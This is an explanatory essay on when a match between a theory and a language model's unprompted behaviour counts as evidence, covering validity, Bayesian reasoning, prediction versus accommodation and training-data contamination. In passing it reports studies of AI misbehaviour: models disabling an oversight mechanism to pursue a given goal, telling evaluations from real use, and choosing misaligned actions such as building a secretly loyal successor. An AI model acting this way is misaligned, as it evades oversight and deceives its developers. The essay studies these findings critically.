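# When a match between a theory and a model's natural behaviour counts as evidence

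## What is being compared, and where model behaviour comes from

Large language models are computer programs that produce text. A growing field uses the methods of psychology to study how they reason, what values they express and how they misbehave. *The Emergence of Social Science of Large Language Models* (Jia and Zhao, 2025) reviews 270 such studies, including one from 2021 and 120 from 2024. Many researchers work with a taxonomy, the set of named categories into which a theory divides its subject. When a model shows those categories without being steered towards them, the researchers often report "convergent validation" of the theory.

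Suppose a researcher believes that language models reason in six ways: by deduction, analogy, recall, enumeration of cases, self-correction and appeal to authority. She defines each one, reads 500 transcripts of ordinary conversations between users and a model, and finds examples of all six. She calls the theory validated, pointing out that nobody had told the model about it or asked the model to reason in any of these ways.

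The researcher is imaginary, but her argument is common. It involves the categories, the behaviour in the transcripts, and her judgement that a pattern in the behaviour corresponds to a category. Any of the three can go wrong. The match is her judgement, which is easy to mistake for a fact about the model.

A category can be too loose to exclude anything. If "recall" covers every reply that states a fact, we are certain to find recall in 500 transcripts. People can also use one name for different things. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of two psychologists who define aggressiveness differently. Psychologist A means overt assault, while psychologist B also includes repressed hostile reactions, so the same evidence can convince B that a test measures aggressiveness and convince A that it does not.

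The transcripts may give a poor picture of what the model does. Five hundred conversations with one version of one model are more like 500 remarks by one person than interviews with 500 people. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, warns against treating 1,000 replies from one model as 1,000 independent participants, which makes the results look far more precise than they are.

A trivial detail can sway the judgement. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated an easy-going patient as compulsively rigid because the patient had leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Someone who reads 500 transcripts with six definitions in mind will find many similarly minor details that seem to fit one of them.

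One mistake can also hide another. Cronbach and Meehl point out that when two measures of the same thing disagree, the disagreement alone does not show whether the first measure, the second or the theory is wrong. Agreement is no easier to interpret, because a loose definition and a generous reader will together produce a match whatever the model is doing.

### Where a model's behaviour comes from

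Even a careful match does not show why the model wrote what it did. The model's output has several sources, which take effect in a fixed order.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until the model predicts well how a document continues. The documents come from a very large body of text that includes books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, compare the resulting model to an author who has to understand the characters in a story. They gave a pretrained model from the AI company Anthropic the start of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. In the model's continuation, David is torn between helping a friend and protecting his own ambitions, and then writes a lukewarm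 reference. To continue such a story well, a model needs some understanding of what people want and how they reason. A model that has only been pretrained can therefore already write deductions, analogies and second thoughts like those in the text it was trained on.

Such a model will continue any document. Post-training shapes it into an assistant that behaves as the developer chooses. The developer trains it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, adjusting the parameters so that preferred replies become more probable. One common technique, reinforcement learning, gives each reply a score, called the reward, and strengthens the tendencies that led to high scores.

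Developers do not always intend those tendencies. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit in its models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Staff later noticed that the word clustered among users who had chosen an optional "Nerdy" personality. That setting accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff audited, it scored replies with "goblin" or "gremlin" above replies to the same problem without them. The habit then spread to samples without the Nerdy instructions, where mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion as in samples with them. GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, showed the habit too, and its training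 examples contained many mentions of goblins.

A goblin would have looked spontaneous to someone chatting with one of these models in its ordinary setting. Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude models express distress at repeated harmful requests and joy after fixing a difficult bug. The researchers know of no way post-training directly rewards this, and they think the model is likely portraying the assistant as a human in that position. They may well be right, but not knowing of an incentive is weak evidence for that explanation. OpenAI did not know of the incentive behind the goblins either until staff compared replies from training, and a researcher with 500 transcripts has no access to those replies.

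After training, a model's behaviour also depends on the prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it replies. The prompt includes the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation and often a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer or business writes and the user may never see. The Nerdy personality's system prompt had instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Much smaller changes to a prompt can also affect behaviour. Lin describes work by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that models had expressed. Each reply also becomes part of the prompt for the next, so a model that reasons by analogy in its first reply may keep doing so merely because the conversation started that way.

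The last step is sampling. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats. When a setting called temperature is zero, the software always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it can pick less probable ones, so the same prompt can produce a self-correction on one run and none on the next. A rare pattern therefore has many chances to appear at least once in five hundred transcripts.

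A match may therefore have rival explanations, which could produce it even if the theory were false. The theorist and the model may have learned from the same texts. A developer may have trained or prompted the categories into the model. The taxonomy may influence how people interpret the outputs. Researchers may use loose criteria for a match and report results selectively, or their measurement may already assume the theory. How far a match supports the theory depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the match if the theory is true divided by its probability if the theory is false.

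### Behaviour that nobody set out to produce

The researcher in the example would answer that her evidence is better than most because it comes from ordinary use, and she has a point. Naturally occurring behaviour is output that a model produces without a prompt or test designed to bring out the theory's categories. Elicited behaviour is output produced in response to such a prompt or test, and it has a familiar weakness.

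Marks and colleagues give an extreme example. They asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other AI assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning, ending with "my secret goal of". The model continued with making paperclips, a common goal of runaway AIs in fiction. Marks and colleagues use the result to argue that models draw on characters from their pretraining text, and it supports that claim well. It would be poor evidence that the model had a secret goal, because they had already written that it had one and the model only had to fill in what it was.

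Most elicitation is subtler. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines research on "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend. In one experiment it discusses, researchers gave models a goal, told them "Nothing else matters", and then let them discover that their developers wanted something different. The models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism to reach the goal. This behaviour could reflect a disposition of the models or obedience to an emphatic instruction. Lin sees a general trade-off between vague prompts, which let the model respond to features the researcher never intended, and overly specific prompts, which end up measuring how well the model follows instructions.

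Ordinary conversations avoid the leading question. They also contain no test for the model to recognise, which matters because models can often tell when they are being tested and might then behave differently. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which models, given a transcript and asked whether it was an evaluation, distinguished evaluations from real conversations with high sensitivity.

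Ordinary conversations lack a control condition, a comparison case in which the theory predicts that the pattern will be absent or rare. Summerfield and colleagues draw this lesson from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Washoe, a chimpanzee whom Allen and Beatrix Gardner had taught American Sign Language, signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. This naturally occurring behaviour caused great excitement, but researchers in the field wrote down the feats that impressed them most and did not ask how often such combinations would occur by chance. Herb Terrace, a psychologist who had begun as an enthusiast, documented every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. The recordings showed that the trainers were unknowingly cueing Nim to make the signs that suited the situation, and Nim's celebrated 16-sign "sentence" was a string of demands for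 an orange.

Users cue models too, so the researcher's transcripts are natural only in the sense that she did not write the prompts. If a user writes "explain inflation to me as if it were a leaking bath", he has asked for an analogy, but the researcher will count the model's analogy like any other.

Natural data sometimes contain groups that can be compared. OpenAI could compare Nerdy conversations with the rest because users had sorted themselves into the two groups, and the difference between the groups was evidence against explaining the behaviour by a broad trend in how people write on the internet. OpenAI still had to examine the rewards and the model's behaviour during training to find the cause. The six-category researcher's transcripts are not divided into groups that could be compared in this way.

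### Three kinds of validity

Psychologists faced much the same difficulty with people. They cannot observe anxiety directly, so they have to argue that answers to a questionnaire reflect anxiety and not something else. In the classic paper on the subject, Cronbach and Meehl use the word "construct" for an attribute that a theorist postulates and assumes to show in people's performance. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure.

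Cronbach and Meehl's worked example begins with a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 a perfect one.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic aspiration, since a student who cares about grades also has reason to sweat. To help decide between the two, Cronbach and Meehl add that the scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense the student is, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class, vocational aim or value-orientation. The lack of correlation with these last three makes it fairly safe to reject academic aspiration. On their view, a construct is justified by its connections to observations and to other constructs, which together form what they call a nomological network.

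The network for self-correction might include the expectations that self-correction becomes more frequent as sums get longer, that a changed answer often follows it, and that it has little to do with whether the user says please. The researcher has stated no such expectations and has only six names and some examples of each. Many psychologists seem to be in the same position. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few of them follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

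Convergent validity is agreement between different methods of measuring the same attribute. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, insist that the methods be independent. Agreement between two very similar methods shows only reliability, which means that repeating the measurement gives the same result. If the researcher rereads her transcripts next month and reaches the same verdicts, she has shown reliability, and a colleague who reads them using her definitions adds only a little more. She would have evidence of convergent validity if a method that did not use her definitions, perhaps a record of where the model changes its answers, picked out the transcripts she had marked as self-correction. So far she has used only one method, and the convergence she reports is agreement between her theory and her own reading of the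 transcripts.

Discriminant validity is low agreement between measurements of attributes that the theory treats as different. Campbell and Fiske describe a set of ratings in which teachers' intelligence and the quality of their voices correlated .63. That correlation is implausibly high, and the usual explanation is a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. The six categories could have the same problem. If most transcripts marked for deduction are also marked for enumeration, the researcher may have found a single category, something like "looks careful", and given it two names. Campbell and Fiske devised the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table for checking convergent and discriminant validity together.

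### What a match might support

Even if the researcher fixed all of this, it would still be unclear what she had validated, because her theory could be making any of three claims.

The most modest descriptive claim is that the six categories are a useful way to sort the model's outputs. This means that different readers apply them alike, that they cover most of the outputs, and that they help predict what the model will write elsewhere. Cronbach and Meehl allow for constructs that serve as a "working reference frame", and they judge these by the number of inferences they make possible. The description must also hold under small changes of wording. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of whether GPT-4, released in 2023, could keep track of a character's false belief. It scored 97.5% on one version, but 0% when the story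 had an object placed on a box instead of in it. Anyone who concluded from the higher score that GPT-4 tracks false beliefs would have been generalising from one wording.

A stronger, causal claim is that the categories name real causes inside the model. When a model writes "wait, let me check that", some process may have detected an error, or the model may have learned that writers often put such a phrase at such a point. More transcripts of the same kind will not show which explanation is right. For cases like this, Lin's review sets a strict condition that the attribute must be present in the system and changes in it must cause changes in the score. Testing this requires intervening on the model, for instance by disabling part of it or by replacing its internal activity on one input with its activity on another, and checking whether self-correction changes as the theory predicts. Lin's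 workflow paper requires such interventions of anyone who claims that a model works by processes like those of human thought, but not of those who only describe behaviour. The same reasoning applies to any claim about an inner cause, human-like or not. Such evidence is scarce, and Jia and Zhao found a lack of explanatory research on the mechanisms behind models' human-like behaviour.

The general claim is that the six categories apply to minds in general. Language models alone could hardly establish it, since they learned from human writing. The researcher would also need evidence from people, and preferably from animals or from systems that learned in some other way, and would need to show that similar outputs had similar causes. Lin describes a result from Strachan and colleagues that illustrates how similar outputs can have different causes. The team gave people and models stories in which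 a character makes a tactless remark, and asked whether the character had known the fact that made it tactless. LLaMA2-70B, which did poorly on most of their other tests, beat both the humans and GPT-4 because it tended to answer that the character didn't know. When the team added stories implying that the character did know, the model failed to adjust. A taxonomy based on the original answers would have put the model in the same category as the people who had understood the story.

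## How much a match between theory and behaviour is worth

Suppose the researcher with 500 transcripts makes the causal claim that her six categories name real processes inside the model. Before she started reading, she gave this claim a 20% chance of being true. She has now found all six categories and wants to know how confident she should be.

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability, answers the question. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is:

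odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

If the theory is true, a match is likely but not certain, because one of the six processes might not show up in these conversations. Suppose she would find a match with probability 0.9 if the theory is true and 0.1 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 2.25 and the probability that the theory is true from 20% to about 69%.

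The 0.9 is fairly easy to defend, but the 0.1 is not. It is tempting to imagine that if the theory were false the model would behave at random, so that six specific patterns would be a remarkable coincidence. But the theory could be false in many ways, and in some of them a match is almost guaranteed. We have to average over them:

P(match if the theory is false) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Each w is the probability that a particular rival explanation holds, given that the theory is false, and the w's add up to 1. Each p is the probability of a match if that rival holds.

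The researcher might give shared training data a weight of 0.5 and a 0.9 probability of producing a match, since a model that learned from the same books as she did would probably write in the ways those books describe. She might give steered reading, in which her definitions shape what she sees, a weight of 0.3 and a probability of 0.8. That leaves a weight of 0.2 for chance, with a probability of 0.1. The probability of a match if her theory is false is then 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.71, or about 1.27, and her 20% credence in the theory rises to about 24%.

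These numbers are invented, and real rival explanations can also act in combination. But the calculation shows why a match is weak evidence when a rival with a large weight predicts it equally well. Shared data alone contributes 0.45 to the sum, so the ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.45 = 2, however well the researcher deals with steering and chance.

If she had instead given the transcripts to readers who did not know her categories, and this had cut the probability of a match under steered reading from 0.8 to 0.1, the ratio would have been 1.8 and her final probability about 31%. If she had read the transcripts herself but used a model whose training text left out her categories, and this had cut the probability of a match under shared data from 0.9 to 0.1, her final probability would have been about 42%. Either precaution alone leaves a rival explanation for the match. With both, the sum would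 have been 0.1, the ratio 9 again, and her final probability 69%.

She would have learned more from finding no match. With the original numbers, the probability of that result is 0.1 if the theory is true and 0.29 if it is false, so it would have lowered her confidence in the theory from 20% to about 8%. Finding a match raised her confidence by only four percentage points, because nearly every explanation led her to expect one.

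Which explanations count as rivals also depends on what she claims. If she claimed only that the six categories are a useful way to sort the model's outputs, shared data would hardly be a rival, because a model that learned six habits from books does have those habits. Steered reading would still be a rival, because it could make her see habits that the model does not have.

Her starting figure of 20% matters too. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, mentions the objection that arguing from a theory's success to its truth commits the base-rate fallacy if the argument ignores how often proposed theories are true. The researcher has no such figure for taxonomies of model behaviour. If only one in fifty of them named real processes, even a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise her estimate to only about 16%.

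### When twelve models agree

Suppose the researcher reads transcripts from eleven more models to strengthen her case and finds all six categories in every one. If she treated the twelve matches as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.27, she would multiply the ratios to get about 17, which would raise her confidence in the theory from 20% to 81%.

Multiplying is correct only if the matches are independent given the hypothesis. This means that if we knew whether the theory was true, learning that one model matched would not change our expectations about the next. Her matches are not independent in this way, because the models learned from much the same text. If the theory is false and that text explains the match in one model, it probably explains the match in the others.

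We can redo the calculation assuming that a single rival applies to all twelve models. If the theory is true, the probability of twelve matches is 0.9¹², or about 0.28. If it is false, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9¹² + 0.3 × 0.8¹² + 0.2 × 0.1¹², or about 0.16. The ratio is about 1.75, which brings her confidence in the theory to 30% instead of 81%. The extra models nearly eliminate chance and count against steered reading. They can't count against shared data, because every match is exactly as probable under shared data as under her theory, so matches from a thousand more models would still leave her below 34%.

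Statisticians have a formula for a closely related problem. Suppose we average n measurements, and the correlation between each pair is r. The average is as precise as an average of this many independent measurements:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Averaging n independent measurements divides their variance, a measure of how much they scatter, by n. When the measurements tend to err in the same direction, with a correlation of r between any two, less of the error cancels and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. The n measurements then count as only n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Twelve models correlated at 0.8 therefore count as 12/9.8, or about 1.2, independent models, and adding more models at that correlation never raises the figure above 1.25.

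The relevant correlation is the one that remains once we hold the hypothesis fixed. Twelve thermometers in a room rise and fall together because the temperature changes, which is no reason to distrust them. We should worry if they all read two degrees too high on the same days. Similarly, agreement between models is a problem only to the extent that it would remain if the theory were false. The formula is also only a guide to how much evidence the twelve models provide, because it concerns the precision of averages, while a likelihood ratio depends on what each rival theory predicts.

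Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003) that two different sources are not always better than one source used twice. In their model, a source is either reliable or gives random answers, and we do not know which.

In a simple version with coders, the people or models that assign text to categories, each coder has a 20% chance of being reliable. A reliable coder reports a match exactly when the theory is true, and an unreliable one reports a match 20% of the time whether or not it is true. If two coders each report a match, the likelihood ratio is about 5.1. If one coder reports a match on two occasions, it is about 7.3. An unreliable coder will seldom report a match twice, so the second report is good evidence that the coder is reliable, which makes both reports count for more. If unreliable coders report a match 60% of the time, the second report is weaker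 evidence of reliability, and the ratio is higher for two coders (2.0) than for one coder reporting twice (1.7).

François Claveau replied in 2013 that unreliable sources may be consistently biased rather than random. A coder who says yes once out of bias will say yes again, so asking her twice adds nothing. With the first set of numbers above, the ratio stays at 2.25 when one such coder is asked twice, while two different coders still give 5.1. This restores the case for using different sources, although Claveau also found that when sources can be partly independent, more independence does not always bring stronger support. A researcher who reads with six definitions in mind is more like Claveau's biased coder than a random one.

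### Whether the taxonomy came before the transcripts

The researcher in the example so far had her six categories before she read any transcripts. Other researchers read the transcripts first and name the categories they find, or start with four categories and add two when some replies fit none of them. Philosophers say that a theory predicts data its author did not use to build it, and accommodates data its author did use.

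Philosophers have long disagreed about whether predicting a result supports a theory more than accommodating a result already known. Barnes (2018), in *Prediction versus Accommodation*, describes a nineteenth-century dispute between William Whewell and John Stuart Mill. Whewell thought that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result cannot have done so by chance. Mill answered that such successes impress only "the ignorant vulgar".

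An example in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* (Mayo, 1996) makes both positions look reasonable. Within a day of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, nineteen callers had claimed responsibility. Their claims were much weaker because they called after the first news reports. Yet in less than a week, investigators had used a piece of wrecked truck chassis they already had to identify the man who had rented the van. Their case was strong even though they too had fitted a hypothesis to known facts.

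John Worrall, whose work Mayo discusses, holds that data support a theory only if the theorist did not use them to construct it, a condition philosophers call use-novelty. This can explain why the callers were unconvincing, since they had built their claims out of the news. Data known before the theory can still meet the condition. Astronomers knew about the oddity in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein published his theory of gravity, but it counted in the theory's favour because Einstein had not used it to build the theory. When a theorist has used the data, Worrall writes, the fit shows only the theory's "adaptability and the ingenuity of its proponents".

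Barnes explains that Worrall later gave such data a limited role. The wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp. A physicist can work it out from the bright and dark bands the light makes after passing through two slits. The bands then support the more specific theory that light is a wave and sodium light has this wavelength, but only if there is independent support for the claim that light is a wave.

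A taxonomy written after reading the transcripts has the same structure. Its core claim is that a few distinct processes produce the model's reasoning, and the researcher uses the transcripts to decide how many there are and what to call them. If she arrives at six, the fit between her taxonomy and the transcripts doesn't support the core claim, because she could have arrived at four or nine just as easily.

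It can be hard to tell what a theorist has used. Mayo notes that Worrall and another philosopher, Ronald Giere, disagree about Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction, which fitted the known pattern that light makes at a straight edge. Worrall thinks Fresnel did not use the pattern to build the theory, while Giere thinks he did, in the sense that he would not have considered a theory that failed to produce it. Theorists of language models face a similar problem. A researcher who has talked to chatbots every day for three years and then writes down six categories has not used the 500 transcripts, but she has used many conversations very like them.

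Mayo thinks the dispute should instead be about whether a test is severe, meaning that the hypothesis would probably fail it if it were false. A hypothesis built to fit the data is certain to pass, but that doesn't mean it would be likely to pass if it were false. For example, a teacher might add up her students' exam scores, divide by the number of students, and conclude that the average is 1121. She built this hypothesis from the scores, so it was bound to fit them, yet it is hard to imagine better evidence for it than those scores.

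The same holds for an opinion poll that finds 45% approval and reports a margin of three points. The pollster fits the estimate to the data, using a method that rarely produces a false one. Mayo contrasts this with a pollster who concludes from every sample that at least half the country approves. That conclusion is worthless whether he reaches it before or after he sees the answers.

By this standard, some of the claims the researcher writes after reading are well supported. "The model changed its answer in 60 of these 500 conversations" is like the average exam score, so long as she can count changes of answer reliably. "The model reasons by six processes" is more like the wishful pollster's work, because anyone who sorts a lot of text into groups will end up with some number of groups, whether or not anything inside the model corresponds to them. Mayo (2014) describes double-counting as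 using data to make a hypothesis fit and then using the same data as evidence for it. Double-counting is sound for the count of changed answers but not for the six processes, because only in the second case could the method easily lead to a false conclusion.

A researcher who revises her categories while reading improves her taxonomy's fit, because each new category accommodates some replies that did not fit before. Hitchcock and Sober's *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004) suggests that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting accidental features of the data that will not recur. In their example, Annie Accommodator sees all the data before she proposes a theory, while Penny Predictor proposes hers after seeing part of the same data and then predicts the rest accurately. If we know nothing else about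 their theories, Penny's success is some evidence that she did not overfit. If they propose the same theory, it makes no difference that Penny predicted some of the data and Annie did not.

When we can inspect both theories, we can sometimes check for overfitting directly. Hitchcock and Sober use a score devised by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

score = log-probability of the data under the best-fitting version − number of adjustable parameters

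If we treat each category as one adjustable parameter, and going from six categories to nine raises the log-probability by 2, the score falls by 1, so the extra categories probably make the taxonomy worse at describing new transcripts. A researcher who revises as she goes could also do as Penny did and develop the categories on 250 transcripts, stop changing them, and see how well they fit the other 250. That protects her against overfitting but not against shared data, which affects both halves equally.

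Some Bayesians think it doesn't matter in itself whether a theory came before or after the evidence. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". Colin Howson agreed, and Barnes sets out his argument. Suppose two general theories start out equally probable. One implies a result outright, while the other has an adjustable constant that someone sets to give the same result. The adjusted version is more specific than the general theory it came from, so it starts out less probable. It is still less probable than the first theory after the result comes in, but only because it started lower. Howson adds that how an author came up with a theory doesn't change whether it fits the facts.

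Mayo objects that this leaves no place for how the test worked. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks for the cases in this field, because the evidence is a person's report that her categories match the transcripts. How likely she was to report a match if the theory is false depends on what she did. If she wrote the categories after reading the transcripts and would have kept rewriting them until they fitted, the probability of a match is close to 1 whether or not the theory is true. The likelihood ratio is then about 1, and her 20% stays at 20%. Bayes' rule can account for the worries of Worrall and Mayo as long as we include the procedure when we estimate the likelihoods. A flat ban on using data twice would still go too far. Steele and Werndl reach a similar conclusion in *Model-Selection Theory*, using a case from climate science, and call the usual intuitions behind such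 a ban too crude.

Writing the taxonomy first therefore helps, but it is not enough. Barnes describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher in which someone correctly predicts 99 coin flips. A guesser would have a one in 2⁹⁹ chance of doing this, so we should conclude that the predictor has a reliable method and trust her about the hundredth flip. We would not have the same reason to trust someone who watched the 99 flips and then recited them.

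Predicting that six common kinds of reasoning will each turn up somewhere in 500 transcripts is much easier than predicting six coin flips. If each kind had a 95% chance of turning up even if the theory were false, and these chances were independent, all six would turn up about 74% of the time. A riskier prediction would be that the model changes its answer in 10 to 15% of conversations about arithmetic and in under 2% of those about recipes.

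A theory that comes first also creates a problem. Mayo quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who points out that when a theorist predicts a result in advance, the experimenter knows what the theory says. The researcher who reads with her taxonomy beside her is in the same position. Mayo (2020) concludes that none of the notions of novelty is necessary or sufficient for a good test.

Honesty about the order in which researchers worked still matters. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, quotes the view that falsely claiming to have predicted a result is "akin to fabricating experimental results". Researchers can preregister a study by publishing a dated record of their hypotheses, the data they will use and their planned analysis before anyone sees the data. This lets readers check whether a result was predicted, but it doesn't make an easy prediction risky.

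### Dismissing every match as imitation

These problems might lead a reader to decide that no match can ever count as evidence, because language models learned from human writing and will always imitate it. In *The Mimicry Trap*, the neurobiologist Gilestro (2026) argues that this way of thinking has a long and bad history. In the pattern Gilestro describes, people are committed in advance to the view that some being lacks a capacity. When the being behaves in a way that would count as evidence of the capacity in anyone else, they redescribe the behaviour as imitation so that they never have to change their minds.

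One of Gilestro's examples is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston who was writing sophisticated poetry by her early teens. In 1772 printers refused to publish her because they did not believe an African woman could have written the poems. Eighteen prominent Bostonians examined her and signed a statement that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still wrote that religion had produced "a Phillis Wheatley" but "could not produce a poet". Probably no poem could have changed his mind. Others treated her education as a reason to think she had merely absorbed what she wrote. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the reasoning in the two cases, not the wrongs.

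He sees the same reasoning in critics who dismiss every achievement of a model because the answers might have been in its training data, without checking whether they were. He has no objection to checking, for instance by testing the model on problems written after its training. He points out that human mathematicians also learn by studying similar problems, and that we do not hold this against them.

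That is a good argument about what a model can do, but a much weaker one about whether its behaviour supports a theory. Wheatley's education did not diminish her talent, but it would have greatly weakened her poems as independent evidence that human minds naturally produce neoclassical verse. Likewise, a model trained on psychology textbooks may reason well by analogy, but its analogies are poor evidence for a theory from those textbooks.

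Gilestro also gives his argument a Bayesian form. Suppose a critic says that models lack some hidden essence of intelligence, and that whether they have it makes no difference to their behaviour or internal workings. Then no observation can count for or against the claim, and the critic's belief in it will never change. A critic of taxonomies can have the same problem. If he treats imitation as the only rival explanation, and always assumes that it predicts a match as strongly as the theory does, the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible match.

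He can't assume that. The probabilities an explanation gives to different possible results can't add up to more than 1. If there are ten possible results and imitation fits them all equally well, it gives each a probability of only 0.1. It can give one result 0.9 only by making the others unlikely, and then it might turn out to be wrong. An explanation that fits every result equally well is therefore a weak rival to a theory that correctly predicts one particular result.

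Some claims about imitation have turned out to be wrong in this way. Gilestro describes work by Li and colleagues, who trained a language model on sequences of Othello moves without ever showing it a board. They could then recover the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Someone who thought the model had learned only which moves tend to follow others should not have expected this. The result rules out a simple version of the claim that the model only imitates, but it does not settle whether the model understood the game.

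Gilestro separates responsive critics from unresponsive ones by asking what evidence would make them concede that a system is no longer merely imitating. They must describe a test that somebody could run, apply it equally to humans and animals, and commit to it before they see the result. He accepts that many sceptics can meet these conditions, including those who suspect that benchmarks reward fluency instead of intelligence. He leaves aside consciousness, which Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) address in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They appeal to inference to the best explanation, which at least requires them to compare imitation with the alternatives.

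To discount a match fairly, a critic would likewise say how much weight he gives each rival explanation, how strongly each one predicts this particular match, and what result would make him lower those figures. The six-category researcher should expect a heavy discount, because people have written about deduction and analogy for more than two thousand years and the model could be imitating them. If she had correctly predicted the frequency of a pattern that no one had ever described or shown in writing, a critic who still attributed the match to imitation would have to explain what the model was imitating.

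## Shared training data as the cause of the match, and how to test for it

Training text could have produced the six-category researcher's match in two ways.

Suppose someone had already published her theory that AI systems reason in six ways. The training data might then include the paper, arguments about it and blog posts describing it. A model could learn from these documents that AI systems reason in these six ways, and it might then reason like that when it plays the part of an AI system. This is contamination, which means that the training data contains the theory, its test items or descriptions of the expected result.

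A match can also arise when no training document mentions the theory. People often argue by analogy, cite authorities and correct themselves in writing. If a researcher draws her categories from watching people reason, and a model learns its habits from what people write, the match between them has a common origin in human language. The match is real, but it is mainly evidence about the training text.

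Contamination and common origin require different tests. Deleting every document about the theory from the training data would remove a match caused by contamination, but not one with a common origin.

### Models that know the questionnaire

Contamination is easiest to study with psychological questionnaires, which researchers often give to language models to measure their personality or values. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025), Han, Song and colleagues tested 21 models on four popular questionnaires covering the Big Five personality traits, personal values, moral foundations and "dark" traits such as narcissism.

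They first tested whether the models had memorised the questionnaire items. They gave each model the name of a questionnaire and the number of an item, asked for the item's text, and scored how close the answer was in meaning to the real item. The average score was 0.31. Their baseline, a general description of the trait that the item measures, scored 0.32, so the result is not evidence of even partial knowledge of the items. When they instead blanked out the most informative word of an item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", the models restored it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

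Evaluation memorisation is whether a model has learned how the questionnaire works. When asked which trait each item measures, the models averaged 0.94, where 1 is perfect and random guessing among five traits would give 0.2. When asked how many points each answer earns, they were off by an average of 0.44 points, compared with 1.6 for random guessing on a five-point scale.

Han and colleagues tested target-score matching by telling the models what score to get on an item and checking whether they got it. The models missed by 0.45 points on average, and the best model missed by about 0.1. Random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73.

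Han and colleagues interpret all these results as evidence of strong contamination, but the score of 0.94 may be the weakest evidence for it. Someone who had never seen a personality questionnaire could work out from the meaning of the words that "reserved" relates to extraversion, so we would expect a score of 0.94 from common origin too. The restored words are better evidence of contamination, at least for GPT-5.

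The results also don't show whether models use this knowledge when someone simply asks them to fill in the questionnaire, a question Han and colleagues leave to future work. Even if a model saw the questionnaire in training, it might have given the same answers without it. To find out, someone has to change the training text and see whether the answers change.

### Changing what a model learns about AI

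Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for one well-known theory in *Alignment Pretraining*. Many writers on AI safety predict that AI systems will tend to deceive people, seek power and resist being shut down. Models sometimes behave this way in tests, but they have also learned from a lot of text, including science fiction, in which AI systems do the same.

The team trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and about 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in what the text contained about AI:

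- The unfiltered model learned from ordinary web text.
- For the filtered model, the team removed documents about AI and about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This took out 9.3% of the pretraining text, which they replaced with repeats of what was left.
- For another model, they added synthetic documents (written by other language models) to the ordinary text. In these documents, AI systems in difficult situations choose the misaligned action, the one that serves the AI's own ends against its developers' wishes. They made up about 1% of the text.
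- The last model got the same amount of synthetic text in which the AI chooses the aligned action.

The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The team took 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources on AI safety, and had thousands of synthetic documents written about each situation. They took the other 1,503 from textbooks and withheld them, so no synthetic document dealt with those situations.

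These are the proportions of misaligned choices before post-training:

| Training text | Article questions | Withheld textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| AI documents filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering reduced misaligned choices by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. Some of the agreement between the theory and the unfiltered model's choices therefore came from text about AI. Those choices were not fully independent support for the theory, because they partly reflected text that had publicized it.

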